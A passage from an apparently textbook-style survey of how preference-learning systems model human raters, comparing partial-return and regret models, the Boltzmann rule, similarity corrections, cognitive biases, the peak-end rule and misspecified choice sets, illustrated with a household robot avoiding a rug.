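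The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance. The start values then cancel and the end values are zero. The whole routes across or around the rug meet these conditions, so the earlier estimates of the rug penalty hold under either model. Clips of a second or two from the middle of a task generally do not. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories, citing Knox and colleagues' finding that partial return poorly describes how people choose between short segments. The human answers in that paper are simulated.

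### Which model predicts people's choices?

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks took $1 away. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments on a ten-by-ten map. The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

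Since these people had learned the reward function, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment. They gave each model one adjustable number, the scale of the rewards, which is equivalent to β. They fitted it on nine-tenths of the data and measured the cross-entropy loss on the rest, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. The last column shows the loss converted into the probability that the model typically gave to the answer the person chose.

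| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual answers well. The researchers deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes the difference between the models easier to see.

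The fitted mixture gives separate weights to the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. The partial return model corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and the regret model to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, so people gave almost full weight to where the van ended up and about half weight to where it had started. Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but it didn't improve any model's predictions.

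In newer experiments, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow one model or the other (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). Each experiment had a control group that they did not try to influence. The table shows how often people in the control groups made the choice that each model predicts for someone who makes no errors.

| Experiment | People in control group | Partial return | Regret |
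|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each segment's score | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Training people in a model | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |

People could also answer "same", so guessing would not necessarily score 50%. The regret model correctly predicted 7 to 15 percentage points more of the choices than the partial-return model. In the training and rewording experiments, the segments came from random moves, so its lead there can't be explained by hand-picked disagreements between the models. Those control groups had also seen the van's running score, which is its partial return, during practice, and if anything this should have favoured the partial-return model. But the regret model still mispredicted more than a quarter of the choices. The two segments in a pair also began in the same state, so these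 results support the idea that people count the end state but don't test whether they count the start state.

The trained groups, with ten people in each, rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

These people all judged vans or spaceships on a grid, using rewards that researchers had taught them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a small robotics study in which five volunteers compared segments with the cumulative return shown above each. In comparisons like those the paper illustrates, most of the volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return, because a segment that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against partial return but only weak evidence for regret, because the volunteers may have cared about graceful movement for its own sake, which the engineers'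 reward function did not include.

It is less clear whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery map, each of which carries the van to a random exit. They compared regret with *change in expected return*, which is the regret formula for tasks without chance with its sign reversed. In a task with chance, a lucky exit raises this measure. Change in expected return matched 67.8% of the control group's choices, and regret matched 65.9%. With ten people in the group, such a small difference is weak evidence that people judge outcomes.

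### What can comparisons reveal?

Even if people did choose by partial return, a learner with unlimited data on their choices could still be unable to tell which behaviour they want. Knox and colleagues prove this for three situations.

The first arises in tasks that can end sooner or later depending on what the agent does. Adding a constant c to the reward for every move raises the total for every three-move segment by 3c, so the predicted preferences between these segments stay the same. But the best behaviour can change completely. If the household robot loses 1 per move, it should get to its dock quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every move, the robot earns 1 for each move on bare floor. It can then collect reward forever by driving in circles and should never dock, even though both reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well.

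The ambiguity is harmless if every course of behaviour has the same length, because each one gains the same amount. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of the reason engineers often force tasks to have a fixed length. Another solution is to include segments that end early and set the reward after the end to zero. If the robot docks on its first move and then sits still for two steps, it gains only c, while a robot that is still driving gains 3c. But this assumes that people see the time after the task as worth nothing, which isn't true of someone who wants the robot to finish and start on the dishes.

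In the second situation, a person who never makes errors compares the outcomes of a safe action and a gamble. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The gamble is equally likely to give 11 or −10, so it averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win gave 9 instead of 11, the gamble would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Someone who judges by partial return gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss. The learner therefore can't work out whether to gamble, however many of these answers it gets.

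Boltzmann errors would in principle distinguish the two cases, but only after a great many comparisons. With β = 1, the person would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win's reward were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9.

When a win is worth 11, a person who judges by regret prefers the gamble whether it won or lost, because gambling was the right decision. When a win is worth 9, they prefer the safe action to either outcome of the gamble. Knox and colleagues also simulated gambles on small maps, where each model learned from 3,000 comparisons generated by its own rule. When certain squares gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, the partial-return learner did not reach near-optimal behaviour on any of ten maps, even with Boltzmann errors in the data, while the regret learner did on all ten.

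The third situation concerns the discount factor, which often affects which policy is best. A one-step segment has no later rewards to discount, so its partial return is the same whatever the discount factor. Comparisons of such segments therefore cannot be used to infer the discount factor.

In theory, regret avoids these problems. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments identify the optimal policies. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in each state. The result holds even if people make errors, as long as they prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time. The proof does not establish that people actually choose by regret.

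### Does the choice of model change the agent's behaviour?

To test whether this matters in practice, Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the van drivers' 1,812 preferences. They computed the best policy for each learned reward function and scored it by the true rewards. A policy scored 0 if it did no better than random driving and 1 if it was optimal. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

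With training sets of about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. In the smallest sets, of about 18 preferences, the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

The result was similar when each model learned from artificial preferences that followed its own rule. With three comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on 51 of 100 randomly generated maps and the partial return model on 41. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

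The partial-return model's score in the human experiment depended on a second round of data. With only the first round, 1,437 preferences, it scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. Both segments in each first-round pair had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so the data could not show whether an extra move was good or bad, which is the constant-shift problem. The researchers collected the second round solely to give partial return a better chance, and included pairs in which one trip ended sooner than the other. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell back to −12.7.

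Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the same problem in 2025. They drew their segments from random moves, to imitate ordinary data collection, so they did not select the pairs that partial return needs. The partial-return learner often did badly, even with answers from people who had learned to judge by partial return. It did better after the researchers added 50 artificial preferences, each comparing a segment that reached the goal early with one that did not end, while the regret learner's results barely changed.

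In this delivery task, the choice of model made little difference once there were enough comparisons of the right kinds. When one kind was missing, the van drove either almost perfectly or worse than at random, depending on the model.

### Limits of the regret model

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. This will be less true in tasks where they have little expertise. For example, a beginner at chess can't tell how much a quiet move has weakened a player's position. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out. Their subjects must therefore have sometimes failed to recognise optimal behaviour, but regret still predicted their choices better than partial return did.

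The model also keeps the Boltzmann rule, so if that rule is wrong about how people err, the model is too. And it assumes that people prefer the better decision even when a worse one turned out better. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and on how the question is put.

Regret is also harder to compute. The learner must know the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers, so it has to solve the whole task repeatedly as its estimate changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a collection of policies in advance and estimating state values from the best of them. Their method was still slower than learning from partial return, and they note that suitable policies may be hard to find in complex tasks.

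Wrongly assuming that people choose by regret may also do more damage than wrongly assuming that they choose by partial return. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, agents behaved worse when they learned from partial-return preferences using the regret model than when they learned from regret preferences using the partial-return model. The researchers don't consider this a serious worry, because people do not appear to choose by partial return.

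Assmus and colleagues object that a person who doesn't know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate regret. In their model, people add up the rewards in a segment and then roughly guess how well the agent would do if it kept behaving the same way. An owner watching the household robot only has to imagine it carrying on, and a robot approaching the dock still looks better than one driving away.

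*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) likewise adds the value of the end state to the rewards in a segment, but it uses the value the person believes that state has. An owner who wrongly thinks the dock is broken will see no point in approaching it. A learner that assumed the owner knew the true state values would infer that the owner places little value on docking. Modelling the owner's beliefs separately could avoid this mistake.

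Both of these models leave out the value of the start state, which the van drivers gave about half weight. Knox and colleagues had tried a model that used the partial return plus the optimal value of the end state, but it never did better than the regret model when they learned rewards from the human data. Nobody has yet run the same test with people's own estimates of the end state's value, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave it to future work.

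*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that some regret-based learners treat all the behaviour in their data as if it came from an optimal policy. If one robot does worse than another because its policy is worse, such a learner attributes the difference to chance in the environment. The paper calls this *likelihood mismatch* and argues that regret-based learners need information about which policy produced each segment.

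### When regret passes for reward

Training methods that assume partial return have often worked very well, even though people do not seem to choose that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both human models have the form

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_A g - \sum_B g\Big)$$

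where g gives a number to each step. If people judge by partial return, g is the reward. If they judge by regret, g is the *optimal advantage function*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. The learner runs the same program either way and finds whichever g fits the answers. If people judge by regret, a designer who assumes partial return will therefore end up with an advantage function and use it as a reward function.

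For the robot and the rug, the advantage function is 0 for every move of the detour, including the last one into the dock. On the straight route, it is −2 for the move onto the rug and 0 for the next move across it, because by then driving on is no worse than turning off. These values describe what the owner wants very badly, since they make docking seem worthless and the second square of rug seem harmless. But a robot that maximises their sum still takes the detour.

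Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all the others are negative, so a policy can collect at most 0 in total, and only by taking a best action at every step. The same policies are therefore optimal for the mistaken reward and the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Learning can also be faster, because each action's score immediately shows whether it was a mistake. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage function than when trained on the true reward.

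A real learner has only an estimate of the advantage function, so the constant-shift problem returns. If the estimate is slightly too high, so that the best moves score 0.1 instead of 0, the robot can earn endless reward by driving in a loop. If it is slightly too low, the robot will try to finish as soon as possible, even in a task that it should continue indefinitely. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare mistakenly using the estimate as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which a constant shift cannot affect. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the true optimal policy ended the task.

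Including segments that continue past the end of the task with zero reward brings the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. A designer could also subtract the best score in each state by hand. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the optimal policy if people actually judge by partial return. They conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is not ruinous on average, but warn against taking this as a reason to trust the partial-return model. Even with the added segments, training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or avoiding its end.

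Their explanation also applies to chatbots. Developers commonly treat each reply as a segment of one step and train the chatbot to maximise the learned score of its next reply alone. In a conversation of many turns, this amounts to a discount factor of zero, which the partial-return model does not justify. If people judge by regret, the score is an advantage, and picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a new training method on the regret interpretation and argues that people judge a response against better ones they can imagine.

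An advantage function is only reliable while the environment stays the same, because it depends on the transition dynamics as well as what the person wants. Suppose a bookcase now fills the row that the robot used for its detour, and there is a wall on the other side of the rug. The learned advantage is still 0 for turning towards the old detour and −2 for driving onto the rug, so the robot will push against the bookcase forever. If it had learned the owner's rewards instead, it could work out that the best route now goes straight over the rug, for a return of 2.

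## Are people's departures from the best choice random?

Partial return and regret are different accounts of what people value in a segment, but both are used with the Boltzmann rule, which treats every departure from the best option as random. Under this rule, a person offered two options picks the worse one less than half the time, and less often as the gap in value grows. But many mistakes have causes, such as impatience or a false belief, that can lead someone to pick the worse option every time, however much is at stake.

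The rule can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because it counts options without regard to whether they are alike.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom, which fixes the odds between two options regardless of what else is available, fails when some of the options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its paint. Under the axiom, the odds of car against blue bus stay at 1 to 1. The two buses are equally good, so the odds between them are also 1 to 1, and each option gets a third of the trips.

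Nobody would expect the commuter to drive less because the bus company bought some paint. It is more plausible that the car keeps its half and the buses get a quarter each, which is how Blavatskyy (2023) describes the example in *Debreu's choice model*. But then the odds of car against blue bus have moved from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which the axiom forbids. (Debreu's own example was about classical recordings. The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) credit the buses to the economist Daniel McFadden.)

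### Near-identical paths

A robot that can move freely, instead of from square to square, has many nearly identical paths available, since it can shift any path by a centimetre. Suppose the household robot can move this way, and the designer's list of options has one route across the rug and three detours a few centimetres apart. The owner still goes round the rug 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, three equally good detours are together chosen three times as often as any one of them, so the learner attributes much of the detour's popularity to the number of detours on the list. The odds of 2.7 to 1 shrink to 0.9 to 1 for each detour, the estimated gap in return becomes −0.1, and the estimated rug penalty w falls from 1.5 to 0.95. That is below the threshold of 1, so the robot drives over the rug, although the owner usually avoided it. With a hundred detours on the list, the estimate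 of w falls to −0.8, which would mean that the owner prefers the robot to drive on the rug.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each path's weight by the number of paths like it. In their model, called LESS for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", the probability of choosing path ξ is

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

where R is the path's reward and s measures how similar two paths are. Similarity depends on features such as a path's length or its distance from an obstacle, and it falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. If the three detours count as fully similar to one another and not at all similar to the rug route, the sum is 3 for each detour. Together they then weigh as much as one detour, and w goes back to 1.5.

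To find out which model describes people better, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 people on Mechanical Turk to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid, then excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a route to the left of the obstacle and a mirror-image route to the right, and 47.5% chose left. The other group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right that were just as short. The Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of this group would choose left, while LESS predicts 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% chose left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. The study was too small to show whether the extra routes drew anyone away from the left. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

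In simulations of a robot learning from demonstrations, each model inferred the reward better when the demonstrator followed that same model. The simulations also showed that the Boltzmann learner learns too much from a demonstration unlike any other possible path and too little from one that resembles many others, because those good alternatives make the demonstration look improbable.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping the mug low over the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body, depending on the task. A program can't add up all the paths an arm could take, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. In the laptop task, the LESS learner's conclusions were more consistent across samples than the Boltzmann learner's when each sample had 10 to 100 paths, but not when it had 300 or more. When the researchers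 pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was more consistent, which they attribute to a few unusual demonstrations dominating the Boltzmann learner's estimate. They could not check which learner was more accurate, because nobody knew the people's true rewards.

A choice between two clips has no room for a duplicate, but duplicates can still distort a reward function learned from many such choices if the raters disagree with one another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the usual method, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards, which ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's average is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A gets the highest reward. If somebody adds a near copy of C, A's average stays at 60% but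 B's rises to 63%, so B now gets the highest reward, even though a majority of raters still prefers A to each alternative. Procaccia and colleagues use a correction similar to that of LESS, giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that near copies then have little effect.

### Biases as planning errors

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) treat systematic mistakes as errors in planning. A perfect planner can find the value V(s) of every state by starting with zeros and repeating the *Bellman update*:

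$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, then averages these sums, weighted by probability. It keeps the highest average across the actions. After h rounds, the values include rewards up to h moves ahead. Each bias changes one part of the formula.

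| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Random error | Replace the maximum with an average that favours better actions, as in the Boltzmann rule |
| Illusion of control | Raise the probabilities to a power n and rescale them, so that for n above 1 the likeliest outcome seems surer than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by the exponential of ω times its value, and rescale |
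| Prospect bias | Shrink large gains and losses with a logarithm, then multiply losses by c |
| Extremal | Replace the sum of rewards with the best single moment |
| Short-sighted discounting | Lower the discount factor γ |
| Short-sighted horizon | Stop after h rounds |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discount steeply at first and more gently later |

For example, an optimist with ω = 0.1 who faces an even chance of 10 or nothing acts as if the chance of 10 were 73%. Someone with prospect bias and c = 2 turns down an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8, although the gamble is worth 1 on average, because the gain counts as 2.4 and the loss as 4.4. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule would infer from repeated refusals that the loss must be worse than 10.

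Other false beliefs about the world can be modeled the same way. Hong and colleagues have the simulated person plan with incorrect transition probabilities, and they derive bounds on the damage from this bias and from short-sightedness. In one of their examples, a person operates a robotic arm without knowing exactly how it moves. The arm goes somewhere the person didn't intend, so the learner infers the wrong goal.

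### When a bias is informative

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people because there is no independent record of a real person's true reward to check an inference against. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. They gave a Bayesian learner the exact type and strength of each simulated person's bias, along with 3, 15 or 30 of that person's moves. They scored the learner by the probability it then assigned to the true reward function.

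They found that every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person, whom they had expected to be the easiest to learn from. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) helped most. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. Biases can therefore be informative, but the result doesn't show whether people have them at the helpful strengths.

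A bias can help an observer learn the reward, because a perfect planner often behaves the same way under many reward functions. For example, a rug owner who never made a mistake would show only that w is above 1. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a perfect planner's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals it completely.

The effect also appeared in a simulated driving task. A driver tries to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner tries to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner resolved only 0.3% of its initial uncertainty. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the front car if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. The learner,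 which knew how far ahead they planned, resolved 50% and 41% of its uncertainty, respectively.

### The short-sighted skater

Chan and colleagues also used a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and one move in five slips sideways. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner goes around a hole to reach the far reward in both cases. Someone who plans only five moves ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1 and behaves differently if it is worth 0. An observer can therefore tell the two cases apart by watching the five-move planner but not by watching the perfect one.

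But the learner has to know that the person is short-sighted. An example without slips shows what happens if it doesn't. The near reward is four moves away, the far one is seven, and γ is 0.9. If the near reward is worth 1, it has a value of 0.73 at the start, and the far reward has a value of 2.13. The short-sighted person doesn't look far enough ahead to see the far reward, and walks to the near one. The learner starts by treating all 25 possible pairs of whole-number rewards as equally likely, so the true pair has a probability of 4%. The table shows that probability after one walk, with β = 10 for the Boltzmann learner.

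| Person | Learner's human model | Probability of the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Perfect planner | 11% |
| Short-sighted | Short-sighted | 5% |
| Short-sighted | Boltzmann | 1 in 18 million |

A learner with the right model of the short-sighted person infers only that the near reward is worth something. Under the Boltzmann model, someone facing the true rewards would pick the near one only about once in 1.2 million tries. A learner using that model therefore gives the true rewards almost no probability, and gives a 94% probability that the near reward is worth at least as much as the far one. A robot acting on this estimate, starting equally far from both rewards, would go to the one that was nearer the person and collect 1 instead of 4.

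On this walk, the bias itself removed about half the probability the learner could have given to the truth, and the wrong model removed nearly all the rest. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in the random worlds and the driving task. Assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed learning much more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another. That assumption could leave the learner worse off than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its prior.

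Some of that harm comes from overconfidence. Chan and colleagues set the mistaken learner's β to 10, so it treats people as quite reliable. In the skating example, a learner with β = 1 would still have moved away from the truth, but only from 4% to 1.4%.

### Judging a whole experience

People who rate behaviour may also depart from the rule by giving some steps more weight than others. The partial-return model assumes that a rater weights every step equally, as *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) states. But psychologists have found that people who look back on an experience rely heavily on its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern called the *peak-end rule*.

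In the best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased by the end.

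If the students' reward was to avoid pain from moment to moment, no value of β can explain their choices, because they picked the worse option 69% of the time. A learner that assumed the rule would infer that the extra half-minute of cold water was pleasant. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to leave their hand in. Most of the students knew which trial had been longer but made little use of this when choosing.

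The same thing happens when people judge somebody else's experience, which is closer to what a rater does. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read ratings of a stranger's discomfort, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the shorter series plus five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of the peak and final ratings (6 versus 8), which matches the judgements.

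The effect occurs outside the laboratory too. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors ended some colonoscopies by briefly leaving the instrument still. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 estimates from the research literature. The peak and the end correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, and the length of the experience had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did.

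The difference between an average and a sum matters only when clips differ in length. If every clip lasts two seconds, ranking them by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by total reward. If the lengths differ, a rater who neglects duration will mislead a learner that assumes the rater adds up rewards. Suppose an owner watches the household robot take a six-move trip and a ten-move trip, both on bare floor, and finds them equally good because they had the same worst moment and the same ending. The learner infers that extra moves carry no penalty, and the robot will then take a detour of any length to avoid a rug.

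How far the peak-end rule applies to raters is uncertain, because most of the striking results involve pain or strong emotion. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which people's average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated the day, and endings hardly mattered. Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects depend on whether the question is general or specific. The rule may also matter less when a rater watches a robot for two seconds and answers at once, because the rater relies little on memory.

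Some researchers have made allowances for the rule anyway. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* loops its videos without a time limit so that raters can review every part. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lets the reward at each step depend on what came before, and suggests using this to learn from customers' star ratings of their holidays. For corrections, Wang and Fitzgerald tried a human model in which a robot's behaviour looks increasingly good up to a peak, then worse until the person steps in. They also score a stretch of motion by the average of its steps, so length alone doesn't change the score.

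### Is the rule good enough?

The Boltzmann rule has often worked, which is a reason to keep it. Hong and colleagues credit it with great success in a variety of applications, including the Pittsburgh taxi study. When many small influences push a person in different directions, treating their combined effect as noise is reasonable. The replacements also have drawbacks. LESS needs a list of the features that make two paths similar, and a model of short-sightedness is useful only if people are short-sighted. The evidence against the rule is also fairly narrow, since it comes largely from a route-choosing study with a few dozen people, from simulated people with one bias each, and from experiments on discomfort.

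A wrong reward function can also produce decent behaviour. In the driving task, a second learning method recovered weights from the seven-step driver. These weights barely resembled the true ones, with a similarity of 0.35 where 1 is a perfect match, but a car that drove by them still achieved 86% of the best possible score.

But that car was driving in the situation it had learned from, and the taxi model's 79% measures how well it predicted routes on the same city's roads. Neither result measures how well the learned reward would work somewhere new, and a reward function is useful mainly because it can be applied in new situations. The short-sighted skater is perfectly predictable as long as both rewards stay where they are, and the Boltzmann learner's mistake causes harm only when the robot starts from somewhere else.

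The Boltzmann rule is therefore easiest to defend when someone chooses between a few clearly different options and can see all the consequences, and hardest to defend for demonstrations of long tasks, where people have to plan and many paths are nearly identical. A designer who doubts the rule for such tasks can still benefit from an imperfect replacement. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. A learner also did better than the Boltzmann one when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, treating a person who stopped planning after a few moves as if they had a low discount factor.

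## What if the person could not see or choose what the machine assumes?

A person can reason well and still mislead a learner that is wrong about their situation. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

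The robot in this example is wrong about the shopper's options. A learner can also be wrong about what a person saw before they gave their opinion.

### The wrong list of options

Under the Boltzmann rule, what a learner infers from a demonstration or correction depends on the designer's guess at the list of options the person chose from. A wrong guess is easy to detect if the person does something that isn't on the list, and the robot can then fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues study the errors that stay hidden because the person's choice is on the list but some of the other entries are wrong.

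Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot crossing four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among the options available to them. The robot assumed a different set of options, inferred the rewards the person assigned to lava and to each time step, and acted on the average of its beliefs about those rewards. The researchers then measured how much true return the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, and they ran the simulation 24 times for each class of error.

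| Class | Robot's list | Best option of all | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Available to the person | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacks | Available to the person | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Available to the person | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacks | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 |

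A negative loss means the error helped, which can happen if it makes the robot more confident in the true reward than the evidence warrants. The median loss was zero in every class, so the errors often made no difference to what the robot did. The B3 average depends heavily on a few very large losses. One run lost 24.7, half of the total for that class.

The losses for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from list X or list Y, for example because both lists include the best option and the person always picks it. If the robot loses return by assuming Y when the person has X, it gains the same amount by assuming X when the person has Y. So the expected loss is zero if the two mistakes are equally likely for every such pair of lists. The theorem does not guarantee this if the designer forgets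 options more often than they invent them.

### How feedback gets reversed

In the worst B3 cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the person could demonstrate only two bad paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. That path was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long trips and lava.

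The same thing can happen with the household robot. Suppose its owner dislikes waiting (−1 per move) and wheels on the rug (−2 per rug square). The robot can take two shortcuts under the sofa, but the owner doesn't know it fits there. The designer knows about the shortcuts but has overlooked one of the long routes.

| Route | Moves | Rug squares | Value to the owner | Owner considers it | On the robot's list |
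|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −18 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 10 | 6 | −22 | Yes | No |
| C | 6 | 2 | −10 | No | Yes |
| D | 4 | 1 | −6 | No | Yes |

The owner sensibly demonstrates A. Suppose the robot uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and starts with four equally likely theories, in which the owner either likes or dislikes moves (by 1 each) and either likes or dislikes rug squares (by 2 each).

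If the owner dislikes both, D is the best route on the list, and the rule gives A a probability of about 1 in 170,000. If the owner likes both, A is the best route and has a probability of 99.97%. Under each of the two mixed theories, routes A, C and D are equally good, so A has a probability of one third. Dividing each of these four probabilities by their sum gives the robot's new beliefs. The table compares them with what the robot would have concluded from other lists.

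| Robot's list | Dislikes both (true) | Likes moves, dislikes rug | Dislikes moves, likes rug | Likes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (correct) | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.002% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A, C, D | 0.0004% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

With the designer's list, the robot's average estimate is +0.6 for each move and +1.2 for each rug square, so it will drive around on the rug for as long as it can. Checking how well the estimates fit the owner's choices would not catch the mistake, because an owner who liked both moves and rug squares would have chosen A almost every time.

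### Is a longer list safer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, because B3 errors occur only when the robot's list omits something the person could have done. In the rug example, adding route B stops the robot from learning to favor the rug. But the robot still concludes that the owner likes long trips, because it treats the shortcuts as options they turned down.

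The peanut robot's list was also too long, and the robot in another of the paper's experiments had the same problem. The simulated person in that experiment considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean "end". The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It lost 0.666, about three times the B2 average. A long list does little harm on average when the person could have chosen the best option on it, but designers often can't be sure that the person could. Longer lists are also more likely to contain near-identical paths, which separately distort the Boltzmann rule.

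Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could look for choices that seem implausible given the list of options it assumes, and ask the person which options they had considered. Their evidence comes from small simulated worlds. Except in the goal experiment, they drew the lists at random, but people don't overlook options at random.

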